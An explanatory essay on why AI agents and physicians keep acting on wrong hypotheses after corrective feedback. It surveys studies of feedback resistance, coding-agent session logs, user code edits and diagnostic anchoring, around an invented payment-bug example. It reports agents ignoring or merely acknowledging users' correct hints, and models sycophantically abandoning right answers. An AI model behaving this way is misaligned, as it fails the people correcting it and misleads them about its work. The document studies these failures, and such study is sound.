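# Why reasoning agents persist in wrong hypotheses despite corrective feedback

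## What it means to persist in a wrong hypothesis

A reasoner persists in a wrong hypothesis when it keeps acting on a mistaken explanation after receiving information that counts against that explanation. Medical researchers have studied this habit in physicians for decades, mostly under the names premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking enough) and anchoring (giving the first information too much weight). AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own do something similar. The *working hypothesis* is the explanation the reasoner currently acts on, such as a suspected disease or the suspected cause of a software fault. *Corrective feedback* is information that arrives after an answer or action and counts against it, such as an error message, a test result, a second opinion, or a user's remark.

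Suppose a company asks an AI coding agent to repair a failing test in its payment software. The test makes a payment and checks that the software files it under today's date. It passes on some runs and fails on others. The agent concludes that two processes are colliding by writing to the same payment record at the same time. This is a sensible first guess, because collisions often cause intermittent faults. The agent adds code to keep the processes apart, and the test fails again. The user then writes "check the time zone conversion". The agent thanks the user but keeps editing the collision code. The user is right, because the software converts each payment's time to a zone several hours ahead and so files evening payments under tomorrow's date.

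The case is invented, but the behaviour is common. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and classified what each agent mostly did once its run could no longer be recovered. In 24% of the runs, the agent recognised that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong cause. Those runs accounted for 39% of wasted steps, with a median of 21 steps each. The agents worked without a user, so their corrective feedback came from the terminal.

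### Models, agents and context

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Reasoning models are language models trained further to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "chains of thought". An agent is a model together with software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command.

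Context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next token. It includes the user's request, the results of commands, and whatever the model has written so far. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, which counts input and output together. After forty steps on the payment test, much of the agent's context may be its own remarks about collisions.

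A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on general text and then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model's answer depends on both its weights and its context, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses "in-context updating" to mean revising an answer in light of new context. The payment agent's weights presumably hold plenty of information about time zones, but it did not change what it did when the hint entered its context.

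### Three failures

To say that the agent ignored the hint runs together three failures, which differ in where the path from hint to action breaks.

The agent may never test the hint. It ignores the user's message or dismisses it with a plausible reason, and no later command touches the conversion code. Scientific agents often leave their own ideas untested in the same way. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the steps in agents' written records across eight scientific domains. They found untested hypotheses in 53% of the records. In 68%, the agent gathered a result and proceeded without using it. In 71%, the agent never changed its beliefs, but this is a weaker sign of trouble because an agent whose first idea was correct has nothing to revise.

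The agent may instead acknowledge the hint, or even the evidence behind it, without changing its plan. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, call this "noticing without acting". They deleted PECAM1, a gene that identifies a certain cell type, from a dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies that type. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". The answer was correct, and ruling out the alternatives is a reasonable way to reach it on a multiple-choice question, but the answer did not reflect the deletion. The payment agent likewise gives thanks for the hint but keeps its plan. It also never tests the hint, which shows that the failures can overlap.

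A bad test is harder to spot. The payment agent might open the conversion code, run the test once at noon, when both time zones share a date, and conclude from the pass that the conversion is correct. It might also respond to feedback by putting real work into the wrong part of the problem. *Seq@K* (2026), a study of how models revise answers under repeated feedback, describes a model that should have declined an off-topic question about painting. When told this, the model rewrote parts of its answer that the feedback had not questioned, and it failed the same criterion on all five attempts.

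Zhao and colleagues traced 30.7% of the errors that decided the outcome of coding agents' runs to an unverified assumption, compared with 4.1% to continuing despite contrary evidence and 4.4% to misreading an output. Contrary evidence matters more after the error has been made. Error signals appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When they did appear, the agent responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. Part of that gap may be because the failed runs involved harder tasks, on which the signals were also harder to interpret.

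A polite reply is poor evidence that an agent has taken a hint. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a coding agent "persists" or "ceases" after a hint. The judge is instructed to look past surface differences and to count a correction as substantive when, for example, the agent revises its working hypothesis or plan based on earlier observations. The payment agent persists by that standard.

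### A hint is not an instruction

When a user writes "Check the time zone conversion", the agent should run the check, because the user may decide how the agent spends its time. The diagnosis behind the instruction is a *hint*, which points towards an answer without proving it, and the user can be mistaken about what is wrong with the code. An agent that runs a fair check in the evening, finds the dates correct and returns to the collision has followed the instruction and properly rejected the hint. If the user had written "leave the collision code alone", the agent's own theory of the fault would not have justified editing that code.

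Real users both correct an agent's work and change their goals. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people's sessions with coding agents, separates "expert nitpickers", who correct the agent's work while their goal stays fixed, from "mind changers", who redirect the goal midway. Nitpickers are the most common type. Mind changing occurs in 4.6% of sessions where the user leaves almost all the coding to the agent and in 8.0% of other sessions. An agent will misread most of these users if it treats every correction as a new instruction, or a new instruction as an opinion.

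### When a change of answer is warranted

An agent's first answer is either right or wrong, and after corrective feedback the agent either keeps it or changes it. *Stubbornness* means keeping an answer despite receiving information that warrants changing it. *Sycophancy* means shifting toward a user's claim more than the evidence for it warrants.

| First answer | The agent keeps it | The agent changes it |
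|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The error stands. This is stubbornness if the information supplied warranted a change. | The agent corrects the error or replaces it with a new one. |
| Right | The answer survives the challenge. | The agent gives up a right answer. This is sycophancy if a user's claim moved it further than the evidence warranted. |

The upper right cell needs careful interpretation because a changed answer may be no better than the old one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), users challenged a Claude model's wrong answers to answerable questions. Depending on the form of the challenge, the model kept 57 to 59% of those answers, corrected 12 to 24%, and replaced 20 to 29% with new wrong ones. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes such cases. In its most demanding condition, the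 model's original answer, the user's claim and the answer supported by a supplied passage are all different, so the reply shows which one the model followed.

Both definitions depend on what the evidence warranted, which the table alone doesn't show. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update *ex ante*, by the support available when the model answers. Credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. Even if the payment fault had turned out to be a collision, the user's hint would have deserved a check, and an agent that skipped it would have been right by luck.

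People find it hard to keep to this standard. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered, and others that the patient deteriorated from an undiagnosed clot. The trainee's flawed reasoning was identical in both versions. Across the six cases, supervisors gave an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a Dutch scale where 6 is a pass.

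Hindsight can also distort studies of agents. Zhao and colleagues' annotators could see the whole run when they located each decisive error. A separate model that read only the opening part of a run, without knowing how it ended, flagged at most 8.7% of the failures before they became irrecoverable. Some errors that look like stubbornness in a finished record were probably hard to see at the time.

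Bayes' rule, from probability theory, is one way to state the standard. It specifies how much a reasoner should change its belief in response to evidence. The *prior* is how likely the reasoner considered something before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is how likely it should consider it afterwards. The size of the change depends on the prior and on how much better the evidence fits one explanation than its rivals. If the agent has logs that show two processes writing to one record, an offhand remark about time zones should change its belief only a little, though perhaps enough to justify a one-minute check. If the user maintains the code and adds that the test fails only in the evening, the agent's belief should change a great deal.

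Physicians rarely calculate Bayesian updates. *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes their first diagnostic hypotheses as priors that they revise by rule of thumb as findings come in. Shapira and colleagues likewise use Bayes' rule as a standard for comparison and do not claim that models follow it, since in ordinary conversation nobody knows the model's starting confidence or the user's exact reliability. In controlled settings, comparison with Bayes' rule can reveal errors that cancel out. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' beliefs with the Bayesian posterior and found that when a model had updated too little on the evidence, social pressure from the user usually moved it closer to the correct belief, which would have counted as better reasoning if only right answers were scored.

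### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Diagnosis works much like the payment case. Physicians form one or a few hypotheses early in an encounter and then gather information to confirm or refute them, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020). Because this information comes in sequence, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) showed participants the history, the examination and the laboratory results on separate screens. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* adds that sequential information makes confirmation bias more likely, meaning that people seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis they already hold.

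Medical researchers also audit diagnostic errors. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* puts the frequency of major diagnostic errors uncovered by autopsies at about 8 to 23%, and describes an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that reviewers who know the right diagnosis will overestimate how probable it was at the time. Researchers studying agents can do better because, unlike hospitals, they can rerun a case with different evidence. Zhang and Li ran the same agent again on data from which they had removed the evidence, and again on data in which they had reversed it.

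The comparison with physicians has at least two limits. First, a model has no fatigue or pride. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* lists fatigue, heavy workloads and frequent interruptions among the conditions that worsen clinicians' reasoning, and van Sassen and colleagues note that negative feedback can injure the recipient's pride. A model's persistence must have other causes, so remedies that help physicians by letting them rest or sparing their feelings won't help a model. Second, a model rereads its own words at every step. A physician's memory of having suspected pneumonia fades and shifts, whereas the agent's sentence "the cause is a collision" stays in its context word for word, unless the scaffolding trims it, and affects every later token.

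### Five explanations

There are five competing explanations for the payment agent's behaviour and similar behaviour in the clinic. First, reasoners may stop looking too early, so that the agent accepts the collision theory before considering alternatives. Second, the reasoner may lack the knowledge to use the correction, and would not recognise a faulty time zone conversion even while looking at one. Third, the hint may not have deserved more weight than the agent gave it, given what the agent already had reason to believe and how reliable such hints usually are. Fourth, and specific to models, the agent's earlier text about collisions is still in its context and could make more text about collisions the most likely continuation. Fifth, training, particularly reinforcement learning, may set a model's general level of deference to other people's claims, and a model with a low level will disregard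 good hints as well as bad ones.

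## How often models fail to use a correction

Researchers have measured this failure in two ways. Some give a model feedback they know is correct and count the problems it still gets wrong. Others read the records of agents at work, where the errors are real but the right correction is uncertain. The published percentages differ widely, mostly because the studies use different denominators.

### When the feedback is always right

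*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to feedback that is about as good as feedback can be. One model, the solver, attempts a problem with a known answer. If it fails, a second model writes feedback on the attempt. The second model can see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It must not reveal the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it does. The solver then tries again with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in its context. The loop ends when the solver succeeds or after ten rounds.

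The feedback had three levels. The lowest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle level, the solver model itself received the correct answer and explained where the attempt had failed. For the highest, a more capable model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation. The solvers were three Llama models from Meta and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

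Detailed feedback helped a good deal. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with the highest grade of feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only whether its answers were correct. The solvers clearly used some of the feedback, so the interesting quantity is how far they fell short of what it made possible.

Jiang and colleagues measured that shortfall against a *target accuracy*, the score a solver would get if it used all the feedback it was given. The target can be below 100% because the second model's feedback was sometimes wrong or too vague to help. For example, if a solver still fails 20 problems out of 100, and the feedback was at fault on 5 of them, the target is 95% and the solver is 15 points below it. Solvers typically improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target. After ten rounds, even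 the best were 15 to 25% below it on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, read the records of problems that the two Claude solvers never solved and sort the failures by cause. It attributed most of the failures to *feedback resistance*, meaning that the solver failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback.

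| Task | Solver | Feedback resistance | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| | with extended reasoning | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| | with extended reasoning | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | with extended reasoning | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
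| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | with extended reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time. But the reported shares cover only problems still unsolved at the end, and some tasks had very few. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the 85.7% and 14.3% on GPQA are what a six-to-one split of seven problems would give. A figure of 100% means that the solver was at fault in all of a small number of failures, not that it resisted all feedback.

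Repeated wrong choices are the hardest part of the result to excuse, because a solver told that its answer is wrong can cross off that option and pick another without knowing anything about the subject. MMLU Pro questions have at most ten options, so a solver that did this would find the right answer within ten attempts. Instead, solvers often stuck to one or two options round after round. In one case, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was that it had settled on "one widely known crop" and should look for the cereal "first targeted for increasing yields". Llama 4 Scout answered wheat again, with much the same argument. The advice was poor, since it describes wheat fairly well, but the feedback still made clear that wheat was wrong, and there were three other options.

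In the hexadecimal multiplication task, the solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none scored above 20% after ten rounds. Both Claude solvers came close to a perfect score on ordinary five-digit multiplication with the same kind of feedback. The second model also made more mistakes in base 16, which lowers the target, but the solvers missed even the lower target. It is hard to call this stubbornness, because a solver that attempts the correction but gets the arithmetic wrong leaves much the same record as one that ignores it.

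Jiang and colleagues checked several possible causes of the resistance to feedback and found no support for them. If confidence made solvers resist, those that gave their first answers a higher probability should have improved less, but the Llama 4 models showed no such link on five-digit multiplication. Familiarity didn't explain the resistance either, since Llama 3.3's accuracy on trivia questions followed no consistent pattern as the Wikipedia pages on their subjects became more popular. Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more prone to resistance. Different solvers also got stuck on different problems, so a core of impossible questions can't account for the resistance. These checks are correlations, and the main ones come from Llama models, so they weaken these explanations but don't rule them out. Forcing the solver to discard answers it had already tried raised accuracy,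 though not to the target, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem.

The design favors models that readily change their answers. Only failed problems go back to the solver, and the feedback is always correct about whether an answer is wrong, so accuracy can't fall. A model that dropped every answer when challenged would do well in this test but badly with a user who was mistaken.

### Newer models

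The solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from early 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent work, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), tested four open-weight models with roughly 30 to 120 billion parameters on questions that each had answered wrongly from memory. The researchers put the wrong answer back into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and supplied passages that contained the right one. They then compared the model's answers with those it gave when it saw the same passages without the earlier reply.

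For Nvidia's Nemotron model, a confidently worded wrong answer earlier in the conversation cut accuracy by 16.1 percentage points, even though the passages contained the right answer. This is gentler feedback than a user's objection, since no one tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong. The drop is also a cleaner measure of persistence than the error rate left after feedback, because the question and passages are identical in both conditions and so can't explain it.

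In a smaller experiment on about 25 questions, Pagadala and colleagues let Nemotron and Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba, search for themselves. The agents often didn't open the page with the answer, even when the researchers put it at the top of the first search results. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked far better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. Even so, Nemotron kept searching until its budget ran out and gave no answer in 19 of 51 episodes. Final answers alone don't distinguish between the failures here, of which there are at least three. An agent that never opened the page, for example, didn't resist the correction because it never read it.

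### What the logs of coding sessions record

In real work there is no answer key, and the people correcting an agent are sometimes wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects in which developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They were looking for episodes of *misalignment*, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 picked out candidate episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

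In this study, the logs show the problem being resolved in only 1,504 episodes, 9.33% of the total. In 91.49% of these (about 1,376), the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. In about 45 the agent corrected itself, and in about 83 the developer took over. Because the 91.49% covers only resolved episodes, it does not show that agents accept nine corrections in ten, or that they almost never notice their own mistakes.

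The log does not record the outcome of the remaining 90.67% of episodes. Developers report failures more readily than they confirm repairs, so agents probably fixed many of these problems without anyone remarking on it, though they may never have fixed others. The 91.49% figure therefore measures only who prompted the fix in the minority of episodes where a fix is visible, not how often agents refused to make one. Self-correction will also look rare in this study because a mistake that an agent catches before the developer complains is not counted as an episode.

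Most of the episodes do not involve a wrong hypothesis. In the most common kind, at 38.33%, an agent broke a rule the developer had set. Agents misdiagnosed the project in 11.56% of episodes, or roughly 1,860. Tang and colleagues describe agents that blamed a stale cache for a build failure confined to particular files, or that kept repairing a program's start-up code when the fault was a mismatched path. They attribute 41% of the misdiagnoses to acting before gathering enough information, but this is one of their less reliable labels, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts on the cause only 72% of the time across all kinds of episode.

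When an agent typed a malformed command or a wrong path, the terminal usually returned an error at once. Agents corrected about a fifth of the resolved errors of this kind on their own, compared with 3% of resolved episodes overall. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment per user message fell, and wrong diagnoses made up a smaller share of the remaining cases. This suggests some progress, though shifts in the mix of agents and tasks could account for some of the change.

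Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from an early release of *SWE-chat*, which has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% when interruptions of the agent are included. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Pushback here includes corrections, rejections and reports that something still fails. It measures how often users objected, and *SWE-chat* gives no rate for what the agent did next.

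The outcomes suggest that much of this pushback eventually succeeds. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Sessions with so many objections probably would not score so well if agents routinely ignored them. However, the ratings cover only the sessions that the logging tool captured, and users may give up on a hopeless session before it leaves a usable record. *SWE-chat* estimates that if such lost sessions made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 51.2.

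An agent working without a user has only its own observations to correct it. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests agents on faults in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines at once. Agents often can't quickly test a diagnosis there and have to reason from the code. In one case, the fault was in general server code, but the bug report focused on how the servers reach agreement. The agent searched for terms related to agreement, and after that its keyword searches no longer turned up the right file. Agents recovered late in 26 (21%) of the 124 usable runs in which they opened at least two source files. Some of the other runs may have needed no recovery, so the remaining 79% is not the failure rate among agents that went wrong.

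### When the user edits the code

Developers also correct an agent by changing the code themselves. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found user edits in 59.0% of the *SWE-chat* sessions they analysed. They then built a test around such edits, SWE-Touch, in which an agent tries to repair a known fault. When the agent reaches the relevant code, a simulated user makes a small, plausible but deliberately wrong change there and sends a message about it, up to three times in a run. The researchers checked that even the known correct repair fails if the user's edit stays in place.

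Across nine models from 2026 and shortly before, the share of faults repaired fell by an average of 7.7 points. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, whereas Qwen3-Coder, the weakest of the nine when working alone, lost 16.5. Tan and colleagues examined the runs in which a model failed to repair a fault it had repaired alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's bad code was still active at the end, and in another 13.9% the agent had replaced it with something else that was wrong. The pattern was different for Claude Opus 4.8, which kept the user's code in only 17.2% of its few new failures and replaced it with something wrong in 37.9%.

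Much of this drop in performance seems to come from agents that rely on an outdated picture of the program and do not reread the part that has changed, not only from agents that yield to the user when they should not. In a further experiment on four of the models, a message without an edit changed results by between −2.0 and +3.0 points. An edit without a message, which put no social pressure on the agent, lowered every model's results, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Like the payment agent, these agents fail to update on new evidence, although the mistake they leave in place is the user's and not their own.

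Tan and colleagues also tested helpful edits, which pointed in the right direction without solving the task, to see whether interruption alone disrupts an agent. They found that it does not, since the average result across seven models changed by −0.1 points. The edits also produced no average gain. Either the agents didn't use the help, or they didn't need it because the same models already repaired 75.1% of the faults alone. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations. A test of whether agents use good help would have to offer it on runs that were going wrong.

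### Evidence that scientific agents leave unused

Ríos-García and colleagues studied scientific agents whose corrections came from experiments. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times, but the percentages on ignored evidence come from a smaller, balanced sample of records in which the agent had written out its reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded each sampled record as a graph. It labelled steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment in a first pass, then drew links between them in a second, for example where one step tests, uses or contradicts another. Every label and link needed a supporting quotation, and software checked that the quotation appeared in the record. The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns, such as a result that the agent obtained but never took into account. On 25 records, the model's coding agreed with that of human experts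 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

The finding that 68% of records had unused results comes from these graphs. The agents revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26% of records, but the total includes records in which nothing contradicted the agent. If evidence refuted the agent's hypothesis in only half of the records, the agents revised their beliefs in about half of the cases that called for it. The published percentages don't include how often evidence refuted a hypothesis.

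Unused evidence is also not always a serious problem. It was most common, at 82%, in routine work such as setting up molecular simulations, where the agents did best. An agent following a standard procedure can often ignore an intermediate result without harm. Unused evidence was least common, at 60%, in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown compound. The 60% is more worrying because neglecting a result in these tasks can lead to a wrong conclusion.

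A second experiment comes closer to testing whether agents can use good guidance. Ríos-García and colleagues took the opening steps of a successful run and placed them in the context of a new one, as if the agent had already carried them out. In routine tasks, one or two of these steps were enough to raise success above the baseline. In the tasks that required harder reasoning, identifying compounds and planning how to synthesise a molecule, success rose only when the context included all but the last one or two steps. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, none of them recent by late 2026.

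### Conversations in which a challenge worked

Results from ordinary chat are more favourable. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, all from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis on its own system and gave the Stanford University researchers only figures for groups of similar conversations. Of these conversations, 49.7% contained *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal. When users responded to friction by challenging the model's reasoning, the outcome was productive in 81.5% of cases, compared with 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request without changing its substance was among the less successful responses.

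These numbers suggest that models don't usually cling to their answers when challenged, but they don't measure how often models accept correct corrections. An outcome counts as productive if the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. That includes conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, the model rightly keeps it, and the user comes to understand it. A conversation in which the model gives in to a mistaken user might also be labeled productive, because the classifier's only input is the conversation, with no independent record of who was right.

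For each set of categories, the researchers checked a model's labels against their own on only ten conversations, taken from another collection. Agreement began at 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. This is little evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million conversations. The large gaps between strategies are probably real, but they may arise partly because the users who challenge a model's reasoning are also the ones who know the subject best.

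Much of the contrast with Jiang and colleagues' test may arise because a chat user who corrects a factual error can state the fact, and the model only has to accept it. In *Feedback Friction*, the feedback had to conceal the answer, so the solver still had to work it out. The conversations in Shao and colleagues' data were also short, averaging 6.5 turns for the least consequential tasks and 12.4 for the most consequential. The data exclude Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, where a model may have spent an hour building on its first idea before anyone objects.

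### The case that nobody has isolated

In the payment example, the user briefly states the correct diagnosis to an agent that is well into a long task and committed to a different explanation. No published experiment appears to isolate that situation, although several come close.

Pagadala and colleagues tested their search agents with a correct hint, with wrong hints and with no hint, but the hint came before the first search, when the agent had no investigation of its own to abandon. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents in the middle of long tasks on websites and finds that even strong models have trouble adapting. However, its simulated users add, revise or withdraw requests, which are new instructions rather than hints. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers disagreement, with six kinds of challenge at three strengths, the mildest being "I don't think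 that's quite right". Each conversation lasts four turns and the analysis stops at the model's reply, so it can't show whether an agent that concedes the point would then act on it.

*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) has the closest design. While an agent explores an unfamiliar codebase, a panel of judges reads its progress and a coach decides whether to let it continue, add a hint, or reject its conclusion and send it back to work. The hints arrive during a live run, as in the payment example. But the coach gives general strategic advice, the agent is trying to understand the code rather than find a fault, and no final test shows whether the coach or the agent was right.

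Existing logs can't fill the gap by themselves, because a developer's hint to one agent can't reliably be replayed with a newer one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains that each message responds to something the original agent did, which the new agent may never do. For example, a complaint about saving changes too early makes no sense if the new agent has not saved anything. The paper instead uses the recording to build a simulated user, which keeps track of what the real user wanted and objects only when the new agent gives cause.

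A simulator of that kind could be adapted to withhold a correct diagnosis until the agent had committed to a wrong one. The experimenter would then copy the run at that point and continue one copy with the correct hint, one with an equally specific wrong hint, and one with no message. The copy with no message would show whether the agent finds the fault unaided, and the wrong hint would show whether it simply follows every suggestion. The main measure would be how often the agent's next commands test the hint.

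## The case that reasoners stop looking too early

If reasoners stop looking too early, the payment agent went wrong before its user wrote anything. It found a cause that fitted the first evidence, stopped looking for others, and gave little attention to what came afterwards. On this view, the reasoner usually has the knowledge it needs but stops before using it. A physician who misses a blood clot in the lung usually knows the signs of one and which scan would reveal it, but has already settled on a diagnosis by the time those signs matter.

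### One patient, three biases

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with a history of heart failure comes to an emergency department short of breath. The triage nurse writes "short of breath, heart failure". Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but hers is caused by a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung.

Anchoring would occur if the physician read the nurse's note before meeting the patient, became nearly certain of heart failure, and then adjusted too little as other findings arrived. Confirmation bias could lead the physician to order a blood test for heart failure but none for a clot, and to attribute a swollen calf to fluid from the failing heart. In premature closure, the physician would prescribe treatment for heart failure and investigate no further. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a primer from the University of California, San Francisco, describes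 premature closure as treating a working diagnosis as final.

In all three versions the woman goes to a ward with the wrong diagnosis, which can persist after the physician who accepted it stops treating her. The Hospitalist's *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* describes a patient admitted for further diagnosis. The emergency resident nevertheless ordered a drug that removes excess fluid and told the night doctor that she was coming in for worsening heart failure.

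*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) places anchoring at the moment when a reasoner first weighs a piece of information, and confirmation bias in the search and interpretation that follow. A pure anchor can be irrelevant, since even arbitrary numbers can shift people's later estimates. A clinical equivalent would be telling a physician "you are the 47th patient today". The nurse's note differs because it names a disease, so it can bias the search as well as the estimate.

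Their proposed experiment would vary whether the early cue is neutral or names a disease, and whether physicians state their hypotheses before or after receiving it. They would also record which tests physicians order, because ordering only tests that could support the favoured diagnosis is direct evidence of confirmation bias. The proposal responds to a study in which patients' suggestions swayed physicians' diagnoses. Nobody had first asked those physicians what they suspected, so the suggestion could have shifted an existing estimate or introduced a new hypothesis. Several of the studies below have the same gap.

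The biases can also work in sequence. According to *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a physician who has fixed on an early feature can recover by gathering evidence for and against the diagnosis it suggests. Premature closure ends that search too soon, and confirmation bias skews it. The paper draws on the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, who lists more than 30 such biases. Croskerry preferred to call them "cognitive dispositions to respond" because "bias" implies reproach, while these are how physicians ordinarily approach symptoms under uncertainty.

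### Evidence from hospitals

The 100 diagnostic errors mentioned earlier come from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died. The researchers reviewed the records and interviewed the physicians where they could. Faulty thinking contributed to 74 of the cases, and organisational problems such as poor communication contributed to 65. The most common single cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause.

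That ranking is weaker support than it seems. Graber and colleagues found 548 contributing factors in the 93 cases that involved any fault, or almost six per case, so premature closure was probably seldom the only cause. The label also nearly restates the error, because any physician who settles on a wrong diagnosis has stopped considering the right one, and in hindsight the right one can easily look like a reasonable alternative. A physician who never thought of a clot could leave much the same record as one who thought of it and dismissed it for poor reasons.

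Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by starting from the early information instead of the error. They examined 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients who, like the woman above, had diagnosed heart failure and were short of breath. The triage note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of the visits. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for the patients' age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots.

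When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits, compared with 13.4% otherwise, and those who did test took 15.5 minutes longer. They ordered the blood test for heart failure more often (78.0% against 71.1%) and diagnosed fewer clots during the visit (0.08% against 0.23%). Within 30 days, however, the share of patients found to have a clot was similar in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%). The mention of heart failure seems to have led physicians to test less for clots without being a sign that clots were less likely.

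However, triage nurses tended to mention heart failure when it was more severe and the patient had fewer recorded risk factors for clots, and they may also have noticed things that no database holds. The 30-day figures are also imprecise enough that clots could have been about a fifth less common among the patients whose heart failure was mentioned. That would justify some of the reduction in testing but hardly all of it, since testing fell by a third. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnoses. Even when the nurse didn't mention heart failure, emergency physicians caught only about one in five of the clots found within a month.

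Stopping early can also be right. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, 25 newly qualified doctors handled 70 simulated emergencies while two assessors looked for biases. The assessors saw premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions and anchoring in 75.7%, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 85.1%, typically within about four minutes. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnoses. But how often reasoners stop early is a poor guide to how often they are wrong, unless their first idea tends to be wrong.

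### A misleading finding, early or late

Researchers had mostly inferred premature closure from wrong diagnoses or incomplete lists of alternatives. Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly by timing how long people read. Readers should hurry through the rest of the case if an early wrong idea ends their search, but slow down if that idea competes with others.

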